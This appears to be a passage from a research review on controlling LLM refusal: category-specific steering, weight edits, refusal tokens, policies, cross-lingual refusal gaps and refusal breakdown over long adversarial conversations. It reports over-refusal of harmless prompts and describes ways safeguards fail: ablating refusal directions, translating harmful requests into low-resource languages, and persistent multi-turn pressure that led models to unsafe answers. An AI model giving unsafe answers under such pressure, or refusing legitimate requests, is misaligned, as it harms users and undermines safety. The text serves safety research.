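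CAST's precision also depends on the model. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compared it with their own method. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST raised the refusal rate for crime prompts from 42.2% to 81.8%, and the model refused only 1.8% of harmless prompts. With CAST, Llama-3.2-3B refused only 41.2% of crime prompts. Llama-3.2-1B refused 48.6% of harmless prompts, the same share as under steering without a gate, which suggests that the gate triggered steering on nearly every request.

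### Writing a category into the weights

Kasliwal and colleagues tried to put category-specific refusal into the weights, so that the model needs no detector at run time. Their method has three steps:

1. Find the MLP output channels that most affect whether the model refuses or complies with requests in the category.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model to refuse these requests and another to comply with them, changing only the selected channels.
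3. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's and add the difference to the original model, multiplied by a strength α.

The edit changes less than 5% of the weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised refusals of crime prompts from 42.2% to 83.6%, but refusals of legal prompts rose from 4.4% to only 42.6%. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 1.0% and 10.8%.

By that measure, the edits look selective. But the harmless prompts can't show whether an edit for one harm also affects another. For that, the researchers ran each edited model on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests sorted by type. These are the refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

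| Requests | Before editing | Hate speech edit | Crime edit | Edit for the row's own category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.3% | 95.6% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Hate speech | 76.2% | 86.2% | 95.0% | 86.2% |
| Health | 50.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Legal | 65.0% | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Sexual | 67.5% | 92.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The crime edit did at least as well in every row as the edit made for that row's category. The hate speech edit raised refusals of hate speech by 10 points and refusals of legal requests by 30. The health row seems to contain only ten prompts, but the pattern holds in the other rows. The edits separate harmful requests from harmless ones reasonably well but barely distinguish between kinds of harm.

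Kasliwal and colleagues present this as useful transfer, which it is for a developer who wants more refusal in every category. For the security firm, an edit against hate speech might also block legitimate work. The likely cause is that refusal depends on many of the same channels across categories. A fifth of all channels were selected for each category, and the sets for two categories had an average overlap of 0.57 (the number of channels in both sets divided by the number in at least one). Two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.11.

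### Setting a threshold for each reason

Refusal tokens give the deployer a setting for how readily the model refuses. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama-3-8B to begin every answer with a special token that announces either a refusal or an ordinary answer. In one version, there were five refusal tokens, each for a different reason. Because the model assigns every token a probability before it writes anything, the software can apply a rule such as

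refuse for reason k if p(k) is the highest of the refusal probabilities and p(k) > T(k)

Lowering T(k) makes the model refuse more readily for reason k, without further training. The table shows refusal rates after the researchers set the threshold for two refusal reasons to 0.1, alongside those of a model with a single refusal token and one threshold for everything.

| Requests | Five tokens, no threshold | Threshold for the first two reasons only | Single token, one threshold |
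|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as a person | 85.2% | 90.1% | 93.8% |
| Have no definite answer | 85.6% | 93.6% | 88.5% |
| Incomplete | 88.8% | 90.1% | 95.0% |
| Unsafe | 99.2% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 85.4% | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Should be answered, but look similar | 11.6% | 11.9% | 22.8% |

The separate thresholds raised refusals where the researchers wanted them and hardly affected requests the model should answer. There was some spillover, such as a rise of nearly 4 points in refusals of requests beyond the model's abilities.

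The researchers also switched off one token at a time. This usually affected only that token's category, but requests that treat the model as a person kept getting refusals for other reasons. For instance, a model might decline to recommend a stock because it lacks current prices or because financial advice seems unsafe, and if both reasons apply, switching off one doesn't prevent the refusal.

The tokens don't fully control the answer either. In a test of the single-token version, the model refused in 46 of the 323 cases where it had started with the token for an ordinary answer. All safety refusals shared one token, so the experiment doesn't show that thresholds can separate crime from hate speech. Researchers could extend the method by giving each type of harm its own token, but the model would have to classify harms reliably, and many requests involve more than one type.

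### Supplying a written policy at run time

A written policy can draw finer distinctions than a list of categories. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game studio that permits blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. A deployer can put such a policy in any model's system prompt, but the paper found that ordinary chat models followed these policies poorly. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, often refused requests that the policy allowed.

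They therefore trained the model on many policies. With eight categories of risk, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which ones to allow, and ten wordings of each gave 2,560 policies. Each training request appeared with some policies that allowed it and others that didn't, so the model couldn't learn a fixed answer. The researchers gave candidate answers a small penalty for each permitted risk, a larger one for not answering and the largest for prohibited content. A refusal therefore scores better than an answer that breaks the policy but worse than a helpful answer that respects it. They used the resulting preferences for supervised training and then DPO.

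The test included policies on weapons, drugs and sexual content, which the researchers had left out of training. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Familiar policies: helpful and allowed | Familiar policies: helpful but prohibited | New policies: helpful and allowed | New policies: helpful but prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 23.7% | 2.0% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
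| After supervised training | 47.5% | 17.2% | 40.4% | 15.8% |
| After DPO | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Training more than doubled the share of answers that were helpful and respected the policy, even for new policies, but it also increased violations. The model gained about 5.5 acceptable answers for every additional violation with new policies, and about 9 with familiar ones. A game studio might accept the extra violations, but a children's service probably wouldn't. The researchers' score favours the trained model because it counts one violation as no worse than one missed helpful answer.

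Zhang and colleagues propose that only authorised customers should write policies and that the provider should review them, because a model that follows any policy will also follow a bad one. Outside developers can add to xAI's fixed safety prompt for Grok 4 Fast but can't change it, so it would suit the children's service but not the hospital.

### Changing the reason and the form

Models also refuse because they don't know something. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares these refusals with safety refusals, using 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one prompt is about something that doesn't exist or that the model can't know, one is an unsafe request, and the other two are answerable versions of these. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest.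 The parts specific to each kind became distinct mainly in the last layers.

Adding either full direction generally made the models refuse more of both kinds of answerable prompt, strongly in Llama and only slightly in Gemma. Adding only the specific part of a direction changed the model's explanation. In the published example, adding the knowledge part produced an explanation about missing information, and adding the safety part produced one about rules and harm.

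This gives a deployer some control over the wording, but the stated reason can then be false. A hospital's model might say that it has no record of a patient when it is protecting the patient's privacy. Because of the overlap, subtracting a refusal vector to permit more medical questions might also make the model less willing to admit that it doesn't know something. This is untested, since the experiments only added the vectors.

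Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, used steering to replace flat refusals with refusals that explain the problem and suggest something safe. They had models answer the same harmful requests under two instructions, one asking for a bare refusal and one for a refusal with a reason and an alternative. The difference in average activations, minus the part along the refusal direction, is the alternative vector, a. For the i-th token of an answer, the method adds

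r₀(1 − √(i/512)) · v + a₀(1 + √(i/512)) · a

so the push toward refusal fades while the push toward an alternative grows. With the settings for Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal strength falls from 1.5 to 0.75 by token 128 and to zero by token 512, and the alternative strength rises from 1.0 to 1.5 and then 2.0. A gate applies the vectors only if the prompt's activations already point toward refusal on average. The method therefore mainly changes how the model refuses, not how often.

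| Answers to harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B | With ALTSTEER | Qwen2.5-7B | With ALTSTEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a safe alternative | 22.4% | 61.1% | 84.3% | 83.1% |
| Offer an alternative but include unsafe content | 2% | 13% | 5% | 7% |

The last row is calculated from the published rates. Llama became much more constructive, but it also let through about six times as much unsafe content in this form. Qwen already offered alternatives and gained nothing. Leaving out the refusal vector let even more unsafe content through, so starting with a firm refusal helps. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that having a model rewrite its refusal in a second pass may give better answers, though it takes more computation.

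### Precision, spillover and the work of adding a category

| Method | Precision | Spillover to other categories | Adding a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category detectors (CAST) | Good on some models, poor on others | Low for distinct topics, higher for similar ones | About 700 example prompts and a search for the layer and threshold |
| Category edits to the weights | Good at sparing harmless requests | High | Two fine-tuned copies, then a new choice of strength |
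| Refusal tokens | Good for broad reasons, untested for separate harms | Low, except where several reasons apply | Labelled refusals, similar harmless requests and retraining |
| Written policy, after training | Fine distinctions, but 5–8% of answers broke the policy | Depends on how well the model follows the text | A new paragraph and a review |

A written policy is the easiest to extend once the model has been trained to follow one. A detector also needs no change to the weights, and Lee and colleagues could repeat most of their experiments within an hour. But each new detector adds to the risk of steering a harmless request by mistake. When Kwon and colleagues tested CAST with a single gate for harm in general, the gate flagged so many mathematics problems that Llama's GSM8K score fell from 74.6% to 0.4%.

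Combining edits to the weights has a different drawback. When Kasliwal and colleagues merged their sexual-content and health edits in Gemma-3-4B, refusals of harmful health requests fell from 53.0% to 39.6%, although refusals of harmless requests also fell, from about 6% to 1.6%.

The extra training data for refusal tokens must be chosen carefully. Jain and colleagues found that teaching a model to refuse questions about events it couldn't know about also made it refuse about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding an equal number of similar but answerable questions prevented this. Whatever the method, deployers should test each change on every category, including those they want the model to answer. A test on everyday requests would have missed the spillover from the edits to Llama's weights.

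## Does refusal carry over to other languages?

Refusal carries over only partly to other languages. Wang and colleagues translated 572 harmful English prompts into 13 languages and gave them to three open chat models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the prompts in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba, a West African language. Gemma-2-9B, the safest of the three, complied with 0.4% in English and 56.6% in Yoruba.

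These figures count any answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, so they overstate the harm in languages that a model writes badly. The riskiest languages may be those a model can write in but has not learned to refuse in. Neuwinger and colleagues used different prompts and counted only unsafe answers. They found that the same Llama model gave unsafe answers to 30.7% of prompts in Korean but 20.4% in Yoruba, probably because many of its Yoruba answers contain nothing usable. Olmo-3-7B gave unsafe answers to 38.6% of prompts in Korean and 4.1% in Welsh.

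A model can be less safe in English than in other languages. Llama-3.3-70B gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of the original English prompts and 5.3% of the translated ones. Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe answers to at most 0.5% of the prompts in each set.

### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang and colleagues computed refusal directions from prompts in several languages and tested each direction on the other languages. Removing the English direction made the models comply far more in every language, and directions from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. Adding the English direction cut Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The researchers conclude that languages in which a model already refuses reliably share one refusal direction.

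They explain that the refusal directions for different languages are nearly parallel, so steering the model toward refusal in English also steers it toward refusal in Thai. They attribute the weakness to how well the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The two kinds form distinct clusters in English but overlap more in other languages, where the harmful prompts that the model answers lie between the clusters.

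To measure the overlap, they used the silhouette score, which for each prompt is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to prompts of the same kind and b the average distance to prompts of the other kind. Tight, distant clusters score near 1 and fully overlapping ones near 0. Llama scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German, but 0.32 in Yoruba, where it refused only about 17% of the harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-7B also scored higher in Yoruba than in German. Wang and colleagues say that Yoruba's harmful prompts form a compact cluster, which raises the score even if the clusters lie close together. That may be right, but then the score is a poor guide to which languages are safe.

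### Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir

Only one language in that study, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource, meaning that it has little text and few tools for training models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Tajik (which is close to Persian) and Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia).

| Language | Compliance without steering | With the English direction added | Silhouette score |
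|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |

On the same model, the score was 0.356 for English and 0.085 for Yoruba. The English direction restored about half of the missing refusals, even in languages where the model hardly ever refused.

Ivanova also computed directions from the new languages and concluded that the Tajik and Bashkir ones have no reliable effect in any language. This test removed the directions and did not add them. Since the model already complied with most Tajik and Bashkir prompts, Ivanova measured the effect as a share of the room left for compliance to rise:

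effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Removing the English refusal direction had an effect of about 0.89 in Tajik and 0.81 in Bashkir. Removing the Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik, and removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more in Bashkir. But Ivanova's conclusion is too strong for Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, an effect of 0.63, and in English from 4.9% to 33.2%.

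The choice of layer may also have put Bashkir and Tajik at a disadvantage. Ivanova took every direction from layer 30, where the English direction worked best. But the Bashkir direction is most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction is most similar to it at layers 20 to 25. The results also come from a single model and from machine-translated prompts, which Ivanova checked using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. A bad translation can hide the harm in a prompt, which makes the model look less safe than it is.

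### Does the model miss the harm or fail to act on it?

Steering can't work in a language where models can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that this inability explains less of the problem than Wang and colleagues suggest. They tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten languages with the most web text, but only 43.9% in the six with the least: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

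They then computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored prompts in the other languages along it. In most languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. The harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores than those in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the level at which the models usually refuse. (The researchers read activations at the last token of the prompt, where the refusal signal is stronger than the harmfulness signal, so their direction may mix the two.)

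Low silhouette scores are compatible with this result, because they count distance in every dimension, while the ranking uses only one. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts lie 4 units apart along one direction and vary with a spread of 1 along each of 100 directions. Then

a ≈ √200 ≈ 14.1, b ≈ √(200 + 16) ≈ 14.7, s ≈ 0.04

which is about Bashkir's score. Yet a harmful prompt would score higher than a harmless one along that direction 99.8% of the time.

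Aziz and colleagues used the signal to build a gate. A small classifier, trained on the high-resource languages, decides whether a prompt is harmful. If the classifier judges it harmful, the software adds the harmfulness direction; otherwise, the software removes that direction. One version uses 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language to help set the threshold. The table gives averages over three models and the six low-resource languages, with d′ calculated from those averages. CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier steering methods, had the same training data as the version with target-language examples.

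| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.9% | 9.8% | 1.1 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 1.0 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 0.2 |
| New gate, no target-language examples | 54.5% | 10.1% | 1.4 |
| New gate, with target-language examples | 67.2% | 12.7% | 1.6 |

The new gate was the only method that made the models' refusals more selective. In Amharic, Qwen2.5-7B initially refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its behaviour showed no sign that it could tell them apart. With the gate and the Amharic examples, it refused 32.2% of harmful prompts and 10.4% of harmless ones. Llama needed the target-language examples, because without them its refusals became less selective than with no steering.

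The researchers also report that steering preserved general ability, but their test could hardly have shown a loss. Before steering, the models scored between 23% and 35% on its four-option knowledge questions, and random guessing would score 25%.

Steering is riskier without a gate to limit which prompts it affects. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* applies the English refusal direction to every prompt. This restored refusals on Mistral and Qwen models with few side effects, but it made Llama-3-8B refuse every harmless prompt. The method helped in four languages, but it did not help in Arabic on any of the four models tested.

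### How far safety training carries

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested whether training in English is enough to make models refuse harmful requests in other languages. They started with Llama models whose refusal direction other developers had removed, and used DPO to train them to prefer refusals over harmful answers. The table shows average attack success in Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, the lower-resource half of their 12 languages.

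| Training data | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All 12 languages | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Training on English alone removed most of the harmful answers, but on the larger model it left 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. The researchers write that training on all 12 languages worked best for both models, but their figures show this only for the larger one. The 12-language set was also 12 times the size of the English one, so its advantage on the larger model may come partly from having more examples.

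These results may make English-only training look more effective than it is. The original Llama models had already learned to refuse in several languages, so the English examples may have reactivated that behavior instead of creating it. The training set also contained no harmless requests, and attack success doesn't measure whether the models started refusing those too.

Krasnodębska and colleagues trained more copies of the smaller model, each on a single language. Training in English and French carried over best to other languages, and training in Latvian and Lithuanian carried over worst. This resembles Ivanova's finding that directions from poorly protected languages transfer badly.

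Neuwinger and colleagues ran a broader test of languages missing from the safety data. They trained models on 44 languages, including English, and also tested them on 16 others. Each cell shows attack success before and after supervised training and DPO.

| Model | 43 trained languages other than English | 16 untrained languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
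| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

Many of the untrained languages are closely related to a language in the training data. Bosnian is close to Croatian, for example, and Galician to Portuguese. Relatedness can't fully explain the transfer, because Llama's rate also fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque, which has no known relatives. Transfer was weakest on Apertus in Zulu, where the rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%, and in Hausa, where it fell from 11.1% to 6.9%.

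Including a language in the training data did not guarantee safety in that language. Amharic was one of the training languages, yet the success rate of attacks on Olmo in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after training. Perhaps the training improved Olmo's ability to write Amharic faster than it taught the model to refuse in it.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) offers a possible mechanism for transfer. It traces safety behaviour to sparse pathways through the layers, some of which several languages share. Responses were safer to begin with in languages that shared more pathways with high-resource languages, and blocking those pathways reduced safety more in these languages. Representation-level training also seems to carry over. Xie and colleagues' method, which removes the refusal direction at random during training, also lowered attack success in Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam without being adapted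 to those languages.

### False refusals by language

Before the extra training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 6.4% of Neuwinger and colleagues' harmless prompts in English, 14.5% in Vietnamese and none in Yoruba or Amharic. It may have refused none in those two languages only because it rarely refuses anything in them.

Training changed these rates unevenly. Llama's average false refusal rate, calculated from the published figures, rose from 4.6% to 4.8% in the trained languages and from 4.0% to 6.8% in the untrained ones. In Irish, an untrained language, it rose from zero to 14.8%. Apertus's rate fell in both groups. Olmo's stayed at about 10% in English but rose from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili and from 0.4% to 43.6% in Estonian, so testing only in English would have missed the problem. Some of the single-language figures rest on fewer than 30 answers, but noise alone is unlikely to explain increases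 this large.

No simple rule predicts which languages will have the most refusals of harmless prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama 2 models refused more harmless prompts in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French, and suggests that models are more cautious where they have had little safety training. Llama-3.1-8B, before the extra training, showed the opposite pattern, refusing 1.9% of harmless prompts in Japanese and 8.4% in French.

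### A safety prompt in one language and a request in another

There is little direct evidence on how well safety prompts work across languages. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the right design, varying the language of the system prompt and of the attack separately. But its safety test measures whether a model protects an access code rather than whether it refuses harmful requests.

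The closest evidence comes from models that accept speech or images. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested an instruction telling models to reconstruct spoken, mixed-language requests in English and confirm what the user wanted before answering. The instruction modestly increased refusals of harmful requests in most models, and the benefit depended on whether the model could understand the speech. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which combines images with text in many languages, found prompt-based defences less effective in that setting and attributed this to the model's own alignment and understanding.

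A safety prompt that only made a model readier to refuse would work poorly in low-resource languages, because the model would also refuse many harmless requests. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, the unsteered models refused 43.9% of harmful prompts and 9.8% of harmless ones in those languages. In high-resource languages, they refused 87.9% of harmful prompts. By a rough calculation, matching that rate in low-resource languages would mean refusing about 51% of harmless prompts if the models became readier to refuse but no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. A prompt that helped the model work out what a request means, as the reconstruction step in *SpeechJBB* is meant to, could do better.

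### Reaching a language that the safety data missed

Multilingual safety fine-tuning has the best results. It reduced average attack success in 16 untrained languages to between 2.1% and 3.3%, depending on the model, and the rate in most of those languages was nearly as low as in the trained ones. Aziz and colleagues tested gated steering on harder languages, such as Khmer and Amharic, while most of the untrained languages in the fine-tuning study are European. Where fine-tuning transfers badly to a language, anyone with access to the model's activations could reasonably add steering with a gate calibrated on a few dozen labelled prompts.

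Neither method can separate a harmful prompt from a harmless one if the model represents them alike, and a safety prompt can't either unless it changes those representations. This limit matters more for Gemma than for Qwen. Of the harmful prompts that Gemma still didn't refuse after gated steering, the classifier had judged 94% harmless. For Qwen, the classifier had flagged 68% of the harmful prompts that weren't refused, so the model failed to refuse these even with the steering direction added.

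A model can also be fluent in a language and still fail to recognise a harm that depends on local knowledge. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced generic harmful terms with real local groups, institutions and events. This lowered attack success on most models, but of the failures that occurred with only one of the two versions, about 45% occurred only with the local names. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that both literal and localised prompts connect only weakly to the representations that English safety training relies on, though its evidence is correlational. Translating a request into English first would help a model with an unfamiliar language, but not with a slur or an extremist group that is missing from its training data.

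## Does refusal last through a long conversation?

Refusal often breaks down when a user keeps pursuing a harmful request. In long conversations where the user did this, three open models went from nearly always answering safely to giving mostly unsafe answers by the end. A safety instruction can lose influence as the conversation gets longer, but length may not be the only cause, because the user's repeated pushing and the model's own earlier unsafe answers can also change how it responds. Research on this loss of influence mostly concerns system prompts, and tests of steering in long conversations rarely measure refusal.

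### When the user keeps asking

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) started each conversation with one of two harmful requests, for specialised medical advice or about building weapons. A second copy of the tested model then played a user who kept pursuing the request, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every answer safe or unsafe.

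The researchers report results by depth, which counts messages from both speakers. The opening request is at depth 0 and the model answers at odd depths, so depth 11 is its sixth answer and depth 101 is its 51st. Up to depth 11, each speaker wrote two versions of every message, and the researchers scored every branch of the resulting tree. For depth 101, they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request.

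| Model | Request | Safe at first answer | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. On the medical request, GPT-OSS-20B lost 44 points over its first six answers and 18 more points over the next 45.

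Something in the conversation must be changing the answers. The table gives the share of safe answers at each depth, and that share would stay level if every answer were an independent draw. More attempts would lower only the share of conversations without a failure, which the table doesn't show.

As the conversations went on, the model's answers became less safe, while Llama Guard judged more of the simulated user's messages safe. More openly harmful requests therefore don't seem to explain the decline, although a message as mild as "go on" can still pursue a harmful aim. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and partial concessions, which remain in the text the model reads, make further compliance more likely. The conversations also continued after the first unsafe answer, so many late failures may just continue an early one.

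The study covers two requests and uses one automatic judge, whose labels may shift as the conversation becomes more hostile. Each model faced a copy of itself, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length alone causes the decline.

Pressure from users can make a model stop refusing much faster than fading plausibly could. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 medical conversations in which users say they intend to treat themselves. The share of unsafe answers rose from 26.4% to 63.0% at the first follow-up, then fell to 53.1% at the second. Of the 2,915 conversations that began safely, 53.7% turned unsafe at the first follow-up, and about 17% of the rest did so at the second. Models that gave safer first answers did not reliably stay safe for longer. Of the conversations that began safely, Gemini 2.5 Pro later gave an unsafe answer in 96.2%, the highest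 share of any model, while Grok 4.3 had the lowest, at 24.4%.

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company reported that new training and policies had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so we can't tell how often the model still fails.

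That update taught the model to use earlier warning signs when judging a later request. A question about medication doses, for instance, means something different after a user has talked about wanting to die. A model that uses these signs can therefore have better grounds for refusing in a long conversation.

### Length without pressure

Long hostile conversations mix several possible causes, which different experiments could separate:

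| Possible cause | What happens | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Fading | The safety instruction or training loses influence as text piles up | Put harmless conversations of different lengths before the same harmful request |
| Pressure | The user repeats, rewords or justifies the request | Change the number of pushes but keep the length fixed |
| Earlier concessions | The model continues in line with its own unsafe answers | Replace those answers with refusals and ask again |

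Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, ran an experiment similar to the first, but with filler text instead of conversation. They gave models harmful tasks that required tools such as web search. The filler was up to 200,000 tokens long and consisted of random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks.

When random tokens followed the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. Length alone can therefore raise or lower the refusal rate, depending on the model.

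Grok didn't become more dangerous here when its refusal rate fell, because it also lost the ability to do the tasks. With 200,000 tokens of filler, it scored zero on harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% as its refusals increased. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of those refusals. The filler may have confused the models, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary long chats.

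### How a system prompt loses influence

A safety system prompt may lose its effect as a conversation goes on, because it usually appears only once, at the start. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports that early versions of its chat model stopped following an opening instruction after a few turns. To fix this, Meta used Ghost Attention, which trains the model on dialogues where it keeps following an instruction that appears only in the first turn.

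In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model keeps following its system prompt as a conversation goes on. They had two copies of the model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French. In every round they asked one copy a test question, and a program checked whether the answer followed that copy's system prompt. Across 200 conversations, adherence fell markedly within eight rounds, and the tested copy even began to follow the other copy's instruction.

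The researchers then measured how much of the model's attention went to the system prompt while it was writing. In the attention head they plotted, from a smaller Llama 2, the prompt's share stayed roughly level while the model wrote an answer and dropped sharply between turns. If attention were spread evenly over all the text, the share would instead fall with every new token, and a 100-token prompt would get 10% at 1,000 tokens and 2.5% at 4,000. The difference suggests that new text from the other speaker matters more than the number of tokens.

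To test whether attention affects adherence, they raised the prompt's share of attention, π, to

π′ = πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1

and reduced the shares of all other tokens to match. With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its instructions better, so lost attention is probably part of the cause. But stronger settings also lowered its general knowledge score.

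None of these instructions concerned refusal. A model that stops following a safety prompt still has its trained refusal, so fading alone can remove at most the protection that the prompt added. That protection was slight in Borah and colleagues' test on Llama but large in Zheng, Xu and colleagues' test on Qwen3, so fading could weaken refusal much more in Qwen3.

Some apparent fading has other causes, such as the model's own earlier mistakes. *SysBench* (2024) found that models follow a system message better when their earlier answers in the conversation are correct, especially if later turns depend on earlier ones. The instruction may also have been unclear from the start. In a simulated investment task in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), GPT-5-Mini kept to its goal consistently when the system prompt stated a requirement explicitly, but not when it left the requirement implicit. Most other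 models changed little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more with the clearer prompt.

### Repeating the instruction

The simplest remedy is to repeat the system prompt during the conversation. In Li and colleagues' tests, this worked best in later rounds, but the repeated text took up a substantial part of the context window.

Reminders may lower drift without stopping it. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far a model's next-word probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying on task. With D for this distance, they fitted

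change in D from one turn to the next = a + bD

If b is negative, drift settles at D = −a/b, where the change is zero. With a = 10 and b = −0.5, it settles at 20. The estimated level for Llama-3.1-8B was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with two. These conversations were short, with reminders at turns 4 and 7, so a slower decline could have gone unnoticed. Safety in Salmani and Lewis's conversations was still falling well after that point, although the user was trying to make it fall.

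Newer models also drift from an assigned persona. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Repeating the full description of the student reduced drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. Intervening only when a monitor detected drift worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule.

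Drift fell most, by 87%, when another model wrote a correction for the specific behaviour that had drifted. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because the correcting model worked from ratings on the same questionnaire that measured the outcome. A similar safety monitor could alert a model to the part of a harmful request it had begun to fulfil, but these experiments didn't test refusal.

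A reminder's content may matter less than it seems. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that inserting a single reminder into long coding sessions improved compliance with format rules by 8.1 points, but a placebo with the same structure that didn't remind the model of its role worked as well. Tests of repeated safety prompts need a similar placebo. They also need harmless requests, because a handwritten safety prompt mainly makes a model more likely to refuse, and repeating it may add false refusals.

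### Drift away from the assistant

Trained refusal may also weaken because a model stops behaving like the assistant that its developers trained. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this shift in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and computed

Assistant Axis = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean activation across the other characters)

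A high position on this axis means the model is close to its usual role as an assistant. The researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end in coding and writing conversations, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, even though the simulated users did not attempt a jailbreak.

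The content of the latest user message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the next answer's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message, not on where the model was before. "Decay" is therefore not quite the right word for this movement. The figures may overstate the latest message's influence, because a message about grief, for example, also indicates what kind of conversation came before it.

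The movement can also reverse. In one conversation, Qwen played an insider-trading broker and gave unethical information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant range. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

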